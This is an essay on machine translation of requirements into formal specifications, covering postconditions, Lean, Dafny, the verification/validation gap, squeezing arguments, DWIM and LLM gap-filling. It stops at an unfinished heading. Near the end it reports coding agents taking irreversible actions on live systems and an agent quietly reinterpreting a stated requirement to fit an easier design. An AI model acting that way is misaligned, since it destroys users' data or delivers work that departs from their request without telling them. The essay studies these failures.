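# Letting machines fill in a specification, and whether people can check the result

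## What a specification is and what gets left out of it

A specification states what a system must do, not how it does it. "The doors must lock when the car starts moving" is a specification, but the wiring diagram of the locks is not. Most specifications begin in ordinary language, which leaves out a good deal that human readers fill in from habit, context or a quick question to the author. A computer cannot check anything against such a sentence until it is translated into a formal specification, a text such as a formula or a line of program code, written in a language with fixed rules of meaning. This translation is called formalization, or autoformalization when a machine does it, as large language models now can.

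The person's intent is what they want, including what they did not say and may not yet have decided. A translation is faithful if the precise form allows exactly what the person intends. This is hard because a precise form must settle choices that the description leaves open. The translator decides these unstated details, knowingly or not.

### One request, two readings

The request "remove duplicates from a list" can be read in two ways. Given the list [1,2,3,2,4], it could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. Someone cleaning up a mailing list would want the first, while someone looking for customers who bought only once would want the second.

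The example comes from HumanEval, a popular set of Python programming problems, where the intended answer is [1,3,4]. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) used it, and one of the team, the Microsoft researcher Shuvendu Lahiri, returned to it in *Intent Formalization* (2026). He writes that a typical language model answers the request with a one-line program that keeps one copy of each number. The program runs and looks right, but it is wrong for a person who wanted [1,3,4], and nothing in the wording of the request would have revealed that.

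A postcondition can. This is a condition, relating input to output, that must hold whenever a program finishes successfully. Slightly adapted, Lahiri's postcondition for the [1,3,4] reading is two lines of Python, with `nums` for the input and `out` for the output:

```
all(nums.count(x) == 1 for x in out)
all(x in out for x in nums if nums.count(x) == 1)
```

The output must contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no other numbers. The list [1,3,4] passes, but [1,2,3,4] fails because 2 occurs twice in the input.

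[4,3,1] also passes, since neither line mentions order. So does [1,1,3,4], because the code counts occurrences in the input and never in the output, which means a specification for removing duplicates accepts a list with a duplicate in it. The version that Endres and colleagues printed has only the first line, and the empty list satisfies it. Their postcondition for keeping one copy compares only the number of distinct values in the input and output, so a program that returned the original list unchanged would pass. These postconditions leave more open than a quick reading suggests, but they do distinguish [1,2,3,4] from [1,3,4], as Endres and colleagues intended.

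The two readings of the request give the same answer on [1,2,3], so nobody would notice the ambiguity from that case. The list [1,2,3,2,4] is a distinguishing example, a concrete input on which two candidate translations give different answers.

### Precise forms in other settings

A regular expression is a pattern that a piece of text either matches or does not. The pattern ` {1,}`, a space followed by a count, matches any run of one or more spaces. Endres and colleagues show GPT-4, an OpenAI model, using it to check that a program had left no spaces in a text. The pattern does not match a tab, and people who ask for spaces to be removed rarely say whether tabs count.

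For behaviour over time, engineers often use linear temporal logic. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, among them G for "always" and F for "eventually", where "eventually" includes the present moment. "Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later" becomes:

```
G(Red => F(Blue))
```

The sentence comes from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which used questions about a panel of lights to study how people understand the logic. A computer evaluates the formula on a trace, a sequence of states with one for each step in time. A trace satisfies the formula if red is on only at step 1 and blue comes on at step 3, but not if red is on at step 10 and blue is off from then on. The formula sets no limit on the wait, and a single flash of blue meets the requirement for every red before it. Greenman and colleagues also give the example of an elevator that must eventually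 arrive after someone presses the call button, and an elevator that took a year would meet that requirement.

The word "if" is also ambiguous. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, discuss the sentence "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown". It can be read as leaving open whether the message may appear when there is no error, which logicians write as `=>`, or as forbidding that, which they write as `<=>` ("if and only if"). The researchers showed twelve conditional sentences built with "if", "when", "while" or "after" to 104 people who work with software requirements, nearly all of them in Germany. When asked what happens if the condition does not hold, respondents chose "not defined in the statement" in 51% of answers and "the consequence does not occur" in 46.9%. The remaining 2.1% picked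 an option meant to catch careless reading. Respondents also disagreed about timing. In 37.1% of answers the consequence came at some indefinite later point, in 29.8% at the same time as the condition, and in 20.1% immediately after it, while 13% treated time as irrelevant. Knowing the subject did not help much. For sentences about an automatic car door, which the researchers expected everyone to understand, 45% of answers were "not defined" and 54.3% were "does not occur". A translator who always uses the same arrow will therefore contradict roughly half of these answers.

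Some languages make the choice on the user's behalf. Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in a computer system, and its documentation includes this rule:

```
permit (
  principal == User::"alice",
  action == Action::"view",
  resource == Photo::"VacationPhoto94.jpg"
);
```

Suppose a Cedar rule permits Alice to view one photo and doesn't mention Bob. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so Bob's request to view the photo is denied unless another rule permits it. The logical arrow `=>` follows a different convention: `A => B` places no restriction on what happens when A is false. A reader who doesn't know Cedar's convention therefore can't tell from the rule alone what happens to Bob.

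The last setting is mathematics, where a precise form can be as short as this line of Lean:

```
example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
```

The text between the colon and `:=` is the theorem statement. The text after `:=` is its proof, here an instruction to run `decide`, a procedure that determines by calculation whether the statement is true. If you change the 5 to a 4, the procedure fails and reports that the statement is false.

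### What a proof checker does

A proof checker is a program that checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, is the most widely used in mathematics. It addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", which is that no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on.

According to Lean's reference manual, Lean has a minimal kernel that only checks proofs. Much larger tools search for proofs, and the kernel must check every proof they find, so a bug in a search tool can make the search fail but cannot get a false statement accepted. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, point out that this suits proofs written by AI, since the check does not depend on the prover being reliable. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose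 AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean, that the converted code passed zlib's test suite, and that the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

The Dafny language brings the same idea to everyday programming. The programmer writes preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after the word `ensures`, and a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets them (*From Natural Language to Verified Code*, 2026).

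### Too loose and too strict

A specification is too loose if it allows behaviour the person does not intend, and too strict if it forbids behaviour the person does intend. Researchers often call specifications without these faults "sound" and "complete", but they differ on which term refers to which fault. The loosest specification is `true`, which every program satisfies.

Real cases are less obvious. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined a Dafny specification that GPT-4 had written for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It has two postconditions. Simplified, they are:

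```
for every x:  x in result ==> (x in a and x in b)
no element occurs twice in result
```

The specification requires that if a number is in the result, then it is in both lists. This excludes wrong numbers but doesn't require the result to include every number the lists share. The people who reviewed the specification still gave it their top label, "strong". Replacing `==>` with `<==>` fixes the problem by requiring that a number be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. For the inputs [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], whose common elements are 4 and 5, the two versions compare as follows.

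| Result | "If" version | "If and only if" version |
|---|---|---|
| [6] | fails | fails |
| [4] | passes | fails |
| [] | passes | fails |
| [4,5] | passes | passes |
| [5,4] | passes | passes |

The empty list passes the original version because a condition on every member of a list holds automatically when there are no members. A program that ignored its inputs and always returned the empty list would meet the specification, and Dafny could prove that it did. In a preliminary check of 64 specifications from the same collection, Lahiri found at least two more labeled "strong" that were too loose. One was for a program that computes the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so a result of one million would satisfy it for most lists.

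A repair can also make a specification too strict. One that demanded exactly [4,5] would reject [5,4], which Lahiri counts as an acceptable answer. Given [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], some people would want [2] and others [2,2], which the repaired specification rejects because it bans repeated elements. Whether a specification is too loose or too strict depends on what a particular person wants, so nobody can tell from the text alone. A translation can also be both at once. In the same collection, GPT-4 took "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy. For someone who wants [1,3,4], the resulting specification rejects that list and accepts a wrong one.

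A specification that is too strict tends to be easier to notice than one that is too loose, because it makes a good program fail the check and somebody may ask why, while a loose one lets a bad program pass and no failure prompts anyone to investigate. This advantage shrinks when a machine writes the program to fit the specification, because the good programs that would fail the check are then never written.

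### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished between verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the result is what the person wanted. The usual slogans are "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. They go back to the software engineer Barry Boehm and appear in a set of UC Irvine course slides.

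Boehm's formal definition of validation, from 1984, is narrower than his slogan. It covers evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements. Taken literally, this would leave the requirements themselves unexamined. NASA's systems engineering handbook is closer to the slogan, treating validation as a check on whether the product will do what the customer intended in the environment where the customer will use it. NASA's engineers do this with an end product, under realistic conditions. A person can also validate a specification before any product exists, by asking whether a program that met it would be the program they want.

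Machines are good at verification, but the main methods, which Lahiri's 2026 article compares, give different degrees of assurance. Tests check a specification on finitely many inputs, so passing them proves nothing about untested inputs. Runtime checks evaluate a postcondition each time the program runs and catch a violation only when it happens. Proofs cover all possible inputs, and checking an existing proof is routine, but obtaining one can take work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that Dafny's verifier may fail to confirm a correct program until someone supplies intermediate facts to guide it.

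None of this addresses validation. A proof that the one-line program keeps exactly one copy of each number could be flawless, and the person who wanted [1,3,4] would still have the wrong program. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Even the most stringent procedure it describes, designed to withstand a malicious author, assumes that the person who wrote the theorem statement made no mistake. According to Lahiri (2024), checking a program against a specification is a mechanically defined problem, but no algorithm can guarantee that the specification matches the user's intent, because the intent exists only informally.

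The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library have run into this problem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated formal statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it, even though the statement is not the Riemann hypothesis. Lean will accept the proof because it does not check whether the name fits the statement. For any theorem not already stated in the library, the guidelines therefore require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim.

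## The argument that the person who needs the translation cannot check it

The Lean community can send a doubtful theorem statement to an expert who reads both the mathematics and the Lean. Most people who describe a task to a machine have nobody like that to ask, and an old argument concludes that they cannot do the expert's job themselves. It has three premises:

1. The person cannot write the precise form, which is why they need the machine.
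2. Judging whether a precise text matches an intent takes the understanding needed to write it.
3. Nobody else knows the intent.

It follows that nobody can check the translation, because the person who needs it doesn't understand it and nobody else knows what that person meant. Suppose someone who can't read Python asks a machine to remove duplicates from [1,2,3,2,4], hoping for [1,3,4], and gets back a postcondition in Python. A programmer could tell what the postcondition requires, but wouldn't know whether the person wanted [1,3,4] or [1,2,3,4].

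People who need the machine have to trust its output, because anyone who can check it could have written it themselves and has less need of the machine. The harm this trust does depends on how often the machine is wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement on HumanEval that used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Among the Python specifications that raised no false alarm on a correct program, only 39.5% rejected every deliberately broken version of it. The rest accepted at least one broken program, and someone who couldn't read Python would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

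People fail to write a formula for different reasons, and the argument doesn't cover all of them. An engineer who is short of time can still check the machine's draft and benefit from it. Someone who understands "if and only if" but has never seen Dafny's `<==>` needs only a key to the symbols. The argument is strongest for people who would get lost in the logic itself, for instance by missing that the specification for common elements accepts an empty list. That group is larger than it sounds, since Lahiri describes the reviewers who labeled that specification "strong" as experts.

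### Where the argument comes from

In the late 1970s, Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who wanted programmers to reason about their programs mathematically, attacked the idea of instructing machines in ordinary language. Its supporters expected it to make life easier for people by shifting work to the machine. In his note EWD667, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra argued that the total amount of work is not fixed. Communicating across an interface is also work, so changing the interface can leave both sides with more to do.

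He also argued that formal notation is useful because a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native tongues. He wrote that what we call the naturalness of ordinary language comes down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He supported this with a sweeping history in which Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, while the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius.

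Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use. He now looks wrong about the difficulty of making them, since language models write whole programs from a few sentences. His point about labour has held up better, because if a machine writes the formula and the person has to work out what it means, some of the work has moved from writing to checking.

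The benefit he saw in notation also goes mainly to the person who writes it. Drafting a postcondition for "remove duplicates" requires deciding what happens to the 2, but someone can receive a finished one without making that decision. Both readings produce well-formed Python, so the rules of the language don't exclude the wrong one.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) identified the same gap in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, but as opponents of program verification. They thought it was bound to fail, mostly because nobody would read the proofs. They also argued that because the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". They thought this self-evident and were distressed to learn that others disputed it. The article opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser to anyone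 offering a precise definition of logical correctness that is meant to equal Rosser's own vague feeling for it: how do you intend to show that they are the same?

They added that a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if the two have independent origins. They worried about programmers who, after a failure, adjust the program to the specification or the specification to the program. The condition matters more now that one model can write both. If the model misreads the request, it can make the same mistake in both, so that the program meets the specification but neither matches what the person wanted.

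The proof of the converted zlib library contradicts De Millo and colleagues' prediction that no verifier would ever report success on a real-life program. The informal step remains, but people may still be able to check it. By the article's own account, mathematicians come to believe theorems through informal scrutiny, as they paraphrase, reuse and generalize them and connect them to other results. If that scrutiny can establish a theorem, it could in principle establish a translation. The objection does show that no machine can certify the step by formal means alone. The practical difference between the two cases is that a theorem may have many readers over many years, whereas a specification for one person's task may have only one.

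Lahiri's 2026 article most clearly states the premise that only the user knows the intent. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers.

Dai and colleagues write ⟦φ⟧ for the set of input–output pairs that a formula φ allows, and ⟦η⟧ for the set that the user intends by a description η. The formula is faithful if the two sets are equal. A solver, which is a program for deciding logical questions, can often show that two formulas allow the same pairs. It cannot compare a formula with ⟦η⟧, because only the user knows that set. Generating specifications automatically in order to check generated code therefore "only relocates the trust problem", in their words. This rules out a fully automatic check but leaves open whether the user can do the checking.

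In an online argument among programmers who work with proof languages, one hoped that machines would translate informal claims into Coq, a proof language comparable to Lean. Another replied that asking a model to turn English into Coq is much like asking it to summarize Coq in English, and wondered what assurance anyone could have about either. The first conceded that the translation is almost useless to people who don't read the generated code. That programmer wanted the translation so that a machine could check the implications of a claim they already knew they wanted to make.

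That concession goes slightly too far, because a person who reads no Coq can still learn something when a proof fails or when two of their claims contradict each other. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of machine-written specifications in Lean, reports that proof attempts by Anthropic's model Claude sometimes exposed defects in specifications that had already passed a formal check for equivalence. A successful proof is much less informative to that person, because the statement it proves may be the wrong one.

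### Whether recognizing is easier than writing

People may be able to read formulas better than they can write them, as most can with a foreign language. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, concedes in a footnote that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, partly because the person choosing can build on what the answers have in common. The two specifications for common elements, one with `==>` and one with `<==>`, differ only in whether the program may leave out shared elements. A person who can't write either specification can still choose between them if someone describes that difference correctly.

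Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, makes a related argument that applies to skilled readers. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long and most people could not check it, but the statement is short. If Lean checks the proof, a human only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem, which Miranda considers far less work than checking the proof. This answers the half of the dilemma that says people who can check the translation have little need of the machine, because someone who could have written the statement unaided may still need help with the proof. It does little for anyone else, since Miranda accepts that the human must understand the statement and the definitions and assumptions behind it.

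The saving also depends on the statement being short. De Millo and colleagues observed that specifications for real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves. Their extreme case was the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. Even someone who could have written a specification of that size could not check it at a glance.

There is also evidence that experts struggle to check specifications. In an experiment that MIT News reported, people judging formal specifications were right about 45% of the time, and trained people did only slightly better than novices. Lahiri's automated checks found two specifications that copy-paste errors had made inconsistent, and the human labelers had missed both. Reference specifications are supposed to be correct, but in the collection that *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* examined, the audit flagged 80 of the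 161 as having bugs at least once. A flag from one of several audit runs is weaker evidence than a confirmed bug.

This suggests that being able to write a specification is not enough to check one reliably by reading it, though it doesn't show that a checker needs that ability. Experts too may have to trust what they cannot reliably check, which makes the dilemma worse for them than the argument assumes. It also suggests that the difficulty comes partly from the method of checking, not only from the checker's lack of understanding.

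### Checking without reading

One HumanEval task asks for the largest index at which a number in a list is smaller than the number before it, or -1 if there is no such index. Dai and colleagues found that one model's most frequent mistake was a specification that allows -1 even when such an index exists. Spotting this in the formula takes some skill, but anyone who understands the task can see that -1 is wrong for the list [6,0,1,2,3], even if they know no formal logic. The right answer is 1, because 0 is smaller than the 6 before it and programmers count positions from zero.

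The premise that judging a translation takes the understanding needed to write it therefore fails for at least some errors. A person who could not write the precise form can still find errors in it by examining its consequences. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, a single pair that belongs to ⟦φ⟧ but not to ⟦η⟧ proves the translation too loose, and the user is the right person to recognize such a pair.

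If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no number of approved examples proves the translation faithful. But "nobody can check the translation" combines two claims, that nobody can certify it and that nobody can catch its mistakes. The argument supports the first claim much better than the second. Catching mistakes depends on which examples the person sees, and something other than the person usually has to pick them. A program could search for inputs on which candidate translations differ, but it will not find what the person meant if none of the candidates matches it.

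Translating the formula back into ordinary language also saves the person from having to read it, but it adds a second translation that they cannot check against the first. The objection in the online exchange applies fully here.

### Hiring someone who can read it

People who cannot read Lean could hire a logician, as people who cannot read a contract hire a lawyer, but they would then have to judge whether to trust the logician. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman is more hopeful and compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

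Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts: how well each expert rebuts the other, whether further experts agree, how people who appraise experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and what their track records are. Levy thinks the list is sound but that novices cannot use it as Goldman hopes, because they lack the expertise it requires. A well-prepared debater may out-argue a real expert. Agreement among experts adds weight only to the extent that their opinions are suitably independent, and an outsider cannot judge how much dependence is normal in the field. In Levy's view, the criteria help people extend trust they have already placed well, but do little for people who have no idea whom to trust.

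The same problem arises when the expert is a machine. Agreement between several models proves little if they share their mistakes. A track record looks more promising. Testers can give a translator descriptions whose correct translations they already know, then count the errors. But this relies on the reference translations being correct, and the 80 flagged specifications out of 161 suggest that they can be wrong. Everyday use also provides poor evidence, because the failures of loose specifications often go unnoticed.

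The example of lawyers also counts, however, against the premise that nobody else knows the intent. A lawyer drafting a will may ask who should inherit if the client's daughter dies first. The client can answer without reading any law, and the lawyer then knows a part of the intent that was not in the instructions. Others can learn much of a person's intent piece by piece in this way, though the person still has the final say. Lahiri's claim that the user is the only oracle depends only on the user having that final say, and his article recommends tests as a stand-in for the user, along with a small number of well-chosen questions.

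### Intent that does not exist yet

When a description is ambiguous, Dai and colleagues take ⟦η⟧ to be the reading that the user has in mind, but sometimes the user has none. Someone who asks for duplicates to be removed may never have considered whether to keep one copy. Showing them the results [1,3,4] and [1,2,3,4] then prompts a decision instead of testing the translation against an existing intent. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and others built to ask users about example results, partly allows for this by accepting "Undef" as an answer alongside "Yes" and "No".

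A translation cannot be unfaithful on details like these until the person has decided them. That weakens the argument, which assumes that the person's intent is already complete. But there is a different danger if the machine settles a detail silently, because the person never learns that they had a choice to make. Comparing the translation with their earlier intent would not reveal the problem, because they had no intent on that point.

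### How a formal notion can match an informal one

Rosser's question has a good answer in the case he asked about. The logician Georg Kreisel gave it in a paper published in 1967, twelve years before De Millo and colleagues printed the question. Philosophers now call it a squeezing argument, and Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the general form. Take an informal concept I, and find two precise concepts, S and N, such that:

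1. whatever is S is certainly I;
2. whatever is I is certainly N;
3. whatever is N is S, by a mathematical proof.

The first two steps place the informal concept I between the precise concepts S and N. The proof then shows that S covers everything N does, so all three cover exactly the same things. Usually there is no such proof. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but not every man over five feet is over seven.

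Kreisel's informal concept was logical validity. Roughly, an argument is valid in virtue of its form if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words, and no way the world might be, makes the premises true and the conclusion false. "Some musicians are rich, some musicians are tall, so some musicians are both" is not valid. If "musician" means "number", "rich" means "even" and "tall" means "odd", the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Such a reinterpretation is called a countermodel, and this one uses only the natural numbers.

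The definition is vague about what counts as a permissible reinterpretation, such as how large a universe of objects it may use. Kreisel's argument still works for arguments in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". In Smith's version, S is the property of having a proof in a standard system of rules. Each rule preserves truth under every reinterpretation, so every argument with a proof is valid. N is the property of having no countermodel in the natural numbers. However vague validity may be, an argument with such a countermodel is not valid, so every valid argument has N. It follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem that every argument with no countermodel in the natural numbers has a proof. Validity therefore coincides with provability, and showing this doesn't require first making the informal notion fully precise.

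Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computation, the other famous match, starts from what a limited human calculator can do by following rules. Such a person cannot distinguish infinitely many symbols or take in an unlimited stretch of the page at once. Turing derived a precise class of computable functions from limits like these, and other mathematicians reached the same class by quite different definitions. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) reports that Kreisel found the analysis "quite convincing" and cited the agreement between formulations as a sign that the notion is stable. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, thinks a squeezing argument can establish this match too, which he admits is a minority view. He also thinks Turing's conditions are slightly too strict, because they assume a workspace of fixed shape, whereas people calculating by hand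 add sheets of paper and throw others away.

So an informal step can be about as secure as any reasoning gets. But these successes depend on conditions that someone giving a machine a task will rarely meet. Smith stresses that people's first ideas about validity conflict, and that somebody has to sharpen them informally before Kreisel's argument can begin. The concept of validity is also widely shared, so generations of logicians could scrutinize each step. And following the argument takes more logical training than writing a typical postcondition, so it doesn't help people who cannot read one.

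The method does suggest an approach to specifications. The person who wants [1,3,4] might agree that any output listing the numbers that occur once, in their original order, is acceptable. They might also agree that any acceptable output must contain exactly those numbers, once each. If the two conditions allowed the same outputs, they would define what the person wants. But [4,3,1] meets the second condition and fails the first, so the conditions leave open whether order matters. The person can settle that by looking at [4,3,1].

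### What would refute the premises

The claim that the person cannot write the precise form is empirical, and a writing test would settle it for particular people and languages. It will be false of many professional programmers and true of most other people.

The argument depends most on the premise that judging a translation takes the same understanding as writing the specification, and this premise is also empirical. An experiment could refute it by showing a mixture of faithful and unfaithful translations to people who had failed to write the specification themselves. If they caught most of the bad translations and accepted most of the good ones, the premise would be false for that kind of task and that way of presenting it. Both rates matter, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every bad translation. To score the answers, the experimenter has to know what the participants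 intend, which is easy to arrange by assigning them an intent. But they would then be checking a translation against someone else's clear instructions, which may be easier than checking it against their own half-formed wishes.

The claim that nobody else knows the intent is partly a matter of definition. If faithfulness means matching what this person wants, no experiment can make somebody else the final judge. But researchers could test how well others predict the person's judgment. They could give a colleague or a model the description and its context, ask for predictions of the person's answers on distinguishing examples, and count how many are correct. High scores would mean that somebody else can do much of the checking. The near-even split among requirements engineers over what "if" implies suggests that, on some questions, predictions based on the wording alone would be little better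 than chance.

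## How machines fill in what was not said

When requirements engineers split almost evenly over what "if" implies, each of them was filling in a detail that the sentence left open. A machine that translates a description has to do the same. It identifies what is open, lists the possible readings, ranks them by context and convention, chooses one, and then either reports the choice or doesn't. For "remove duplicates", it would list both readings, choose the more usual one, write the postcondition to match, and report which reading it chose.

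A machine can't choose a reading it never listed, however good its ranking is. If it makes a bad choice but reports it, the person can still reverse it. Programs from the 1970s carried out these steps separately, which makes it easy to see where they went wrong.

### Do What I Mean

In *History of Interlisp*, Teitelman recalls his annoyance at a Fortran compiler that reported he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70. He thought that if the compiler could identify the misspelling, it should have accepted the word and continued. In 1970, at the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, he added a facility called "Do What I Mean", or DWIM, to the company's version of the programming language Lisp.

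DWIM ran when Lisp encountered a name that had no definition. It measured how closely the name matched each known name suited to the context, allowing for common slips such as doubled or swapped letters. If the best match was very close, DWIM made the correction, printed a message and let the program continue. Otherwise it showed the match and asked for approval. If nobody answered in time, it defaulted to yes or no depending on how close the match was, so a user could leave and come back to a finished computation with several corrections in it.

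In an example from the *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, a user defines the factorial function with five mistakes: two misspelled names, an extra parenthesis, and two digits typed in place of parentheses because the user missed the shift key. When the user asks for the factorial of 3, DWIM repairs the mistakes, asking for approval of the two that involve digits, and prints the right answer, 6. It also repairs the stored definition. Users could switch from "trusting" to "cautious" mode, in which DWIM asked before most changes.

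Teitelman concedes that some people reviled DWIM. According to the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, he had built it around his own typing errors, and it often corrected other people's badly. Some of those people said the name stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". A 1984 bug report at Xerox, Sannella's *DWIM tries to interpret type-in as edit commands*, rates the problem's impact as "Annoying" and its frequency as "Everytime". Daly (2023), in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, quotes an objection of principle from a textbook: extensions that make Lisp accept more expressions are dangerous because they hide errors that would otherwise be easy to detect.

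The manual argued that a wrong correction does no harm, since the user would have had to step in anyway and can undo the change. The one exception it allowed was a correction that started something destructive, which it said had not yet happened. The Jargon File describes such a case. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where the editor marked backup files with a `$` at the end of their names. A programmer typed `delete *$` to get rid of his backups, but there weren't any. DWIM displayed a message that it was assuming he meant `delete *` and began to delete every file on the disk. He stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen.

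The story may have been embellished, but it shows two faults in DWIM. It treated an ordinary result, finding no backup files, as an error. It also reported its choice only as it acted, so the report came too late to be of much use. Today's coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files, carry the same risk. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists products from several companies, including Replit, Gemini CLI and Cursor, whose agents have taken irreversible actions on live systems.

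DWIM was also limited to cases that triggered an error. A program that follows the wrong reading of "remove duplicates" runs without one, so DWIM would not step in.

### Completing a description from its context

A prototype from the University of Southern California handled descriptions that were correct but incomplete. Balzer, Goldman and Wile (*Informality in Program Specifications*, 1977) had studied real software specifications and found that writers constantly gave partial descriptions, which readers completed from the surrounding text. If the context allowed exactly one completion, the prototype could supply it. If it allowed none, the description was inconsistent with its context, and if it allowed several, the user had to choose.

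For each gap, the prototype listed possible completions from most to least plausible. It tried the first and tested whether the program so far made sense. If the test passed, it moved on to the next gap. If the test failed, it went back to the most recent choice and tried the next candidate. The tests included running the program symbolically, with placeholders instead of real data, so one run covered many possible inputs. The prototype went through each loop once, for a generic element, and treated both branches of a conditional as possible. It rejected a combination of choices if, for example, one branch of a conditional could never run.

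One of the examples describes a system that sends incoming messages to offices according to keywords in the text. Among its editing rules is an instruction to replace all line feeds (the characters that start a new line) with spaces. The prototype completed it as follows:

1. "Replace" needs a place where the replacement happens. The context supplies the text of the message that the system is editing.
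2. The operation handles one item at a time, but "all line feeds" is plural, so the program needs a loop.
3. The only line feeds that the program can replace in that text are the ones it contains, so the loop covers those and no others.

In another sentence, each message goes to every "assigned" office, with no mention of what the office is assigned to. Elsewhere in the description, offices are assigned both to messages and to keywords. The prototype chose the offices assigned to the message, because the opening sentence presents assignment as preparation for distribution.

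The whole example required about 61 such decisions, and the prototype got all but one right. It mistakenly sent the offices the edited message, stripped of punctuation, instead of the original. The prototype could not represent an object's state before a change, so "the original message" was never among its candidates. No test caught the mistake, because a program that sends out edited messages is still well formed.

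The score of 60 out of 61 makes the prototype look better than it is, because the researchers bracketed the sentences by hand so the prototype didn't have to work out the grammar, and they added new abilities whenever an example exposed a problem. They warned that it might fail on new examples of the same difficulty. Their second example, a schedule for sharing a satellite channel, is in one way more impressive, because the prototype exposed a gap in a real specification, though it could not fill it. A check failed because the text never explained how to calculate the length of each transmission, and the real specification behind the example turned out not to explain it either.

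It also recorded its assumptions and asked the user about ambiguities it could not resolve. Balzer (1975), in *Imprecise Program Specification*, had suggested that such a system also generate test cases to probe areas it might have misunderstood.

### What language models do

A language model writes its answer a fragment at a time, and its training determines which fragments are likely to follow the text so far. This lets it fill far more kinds of gaps than the 1977 prototype could, without hand-built rules about line feeds or offices. But the process doesn't require it to list alternative readings, and it usually writes finished code for the most likely reading without showing the others.

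Giving a model the same request several times often doesn't reveal the other readings. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this on simple Python problems whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They drew ten programs for each problem from each of three models. Depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the problems. On 23% to 55% of the problems, all ten behaved identically and also failed the original problem's tests.

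In one problem, which was unclear even in its original wording, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer. For the list [3, 7.5, "a"], the model would return 7.5 instead of 3. It would be unfair to blame the model for not knowing what the tests required, but a user who sees ten identical answers has no sign that there was anything to decide.

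Newer models often reason in writing before they answer, and they sometimes weigh alternatives there, but the user may not hear of it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a task in which new data should repair the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that had already converted correctly. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was right. It then preferred a design that could also overwrite good fields, noted in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and was ready to build it. The agent was reinterpreting a requirement the user had stated, which is worse than filling a gap.

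Wang and Zhang got agents to report such choices before writing any code. In a message presented as coming from the people who wrote the task, they asked where a requirement could be handled differently from what the text states. The agent then had to check each reported choice against the description. With GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, the share of tasks completed on a set of 113 rose from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. The framing seems to matter. In a single run without the adviser's role, the agent did no better than one that received no extra message, and asking it to look for its own mistakes barely helped. These comparisons rest on differences of six or seven tasks, so they are suggestive at best.

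### How often models meet requirements that nobody stated

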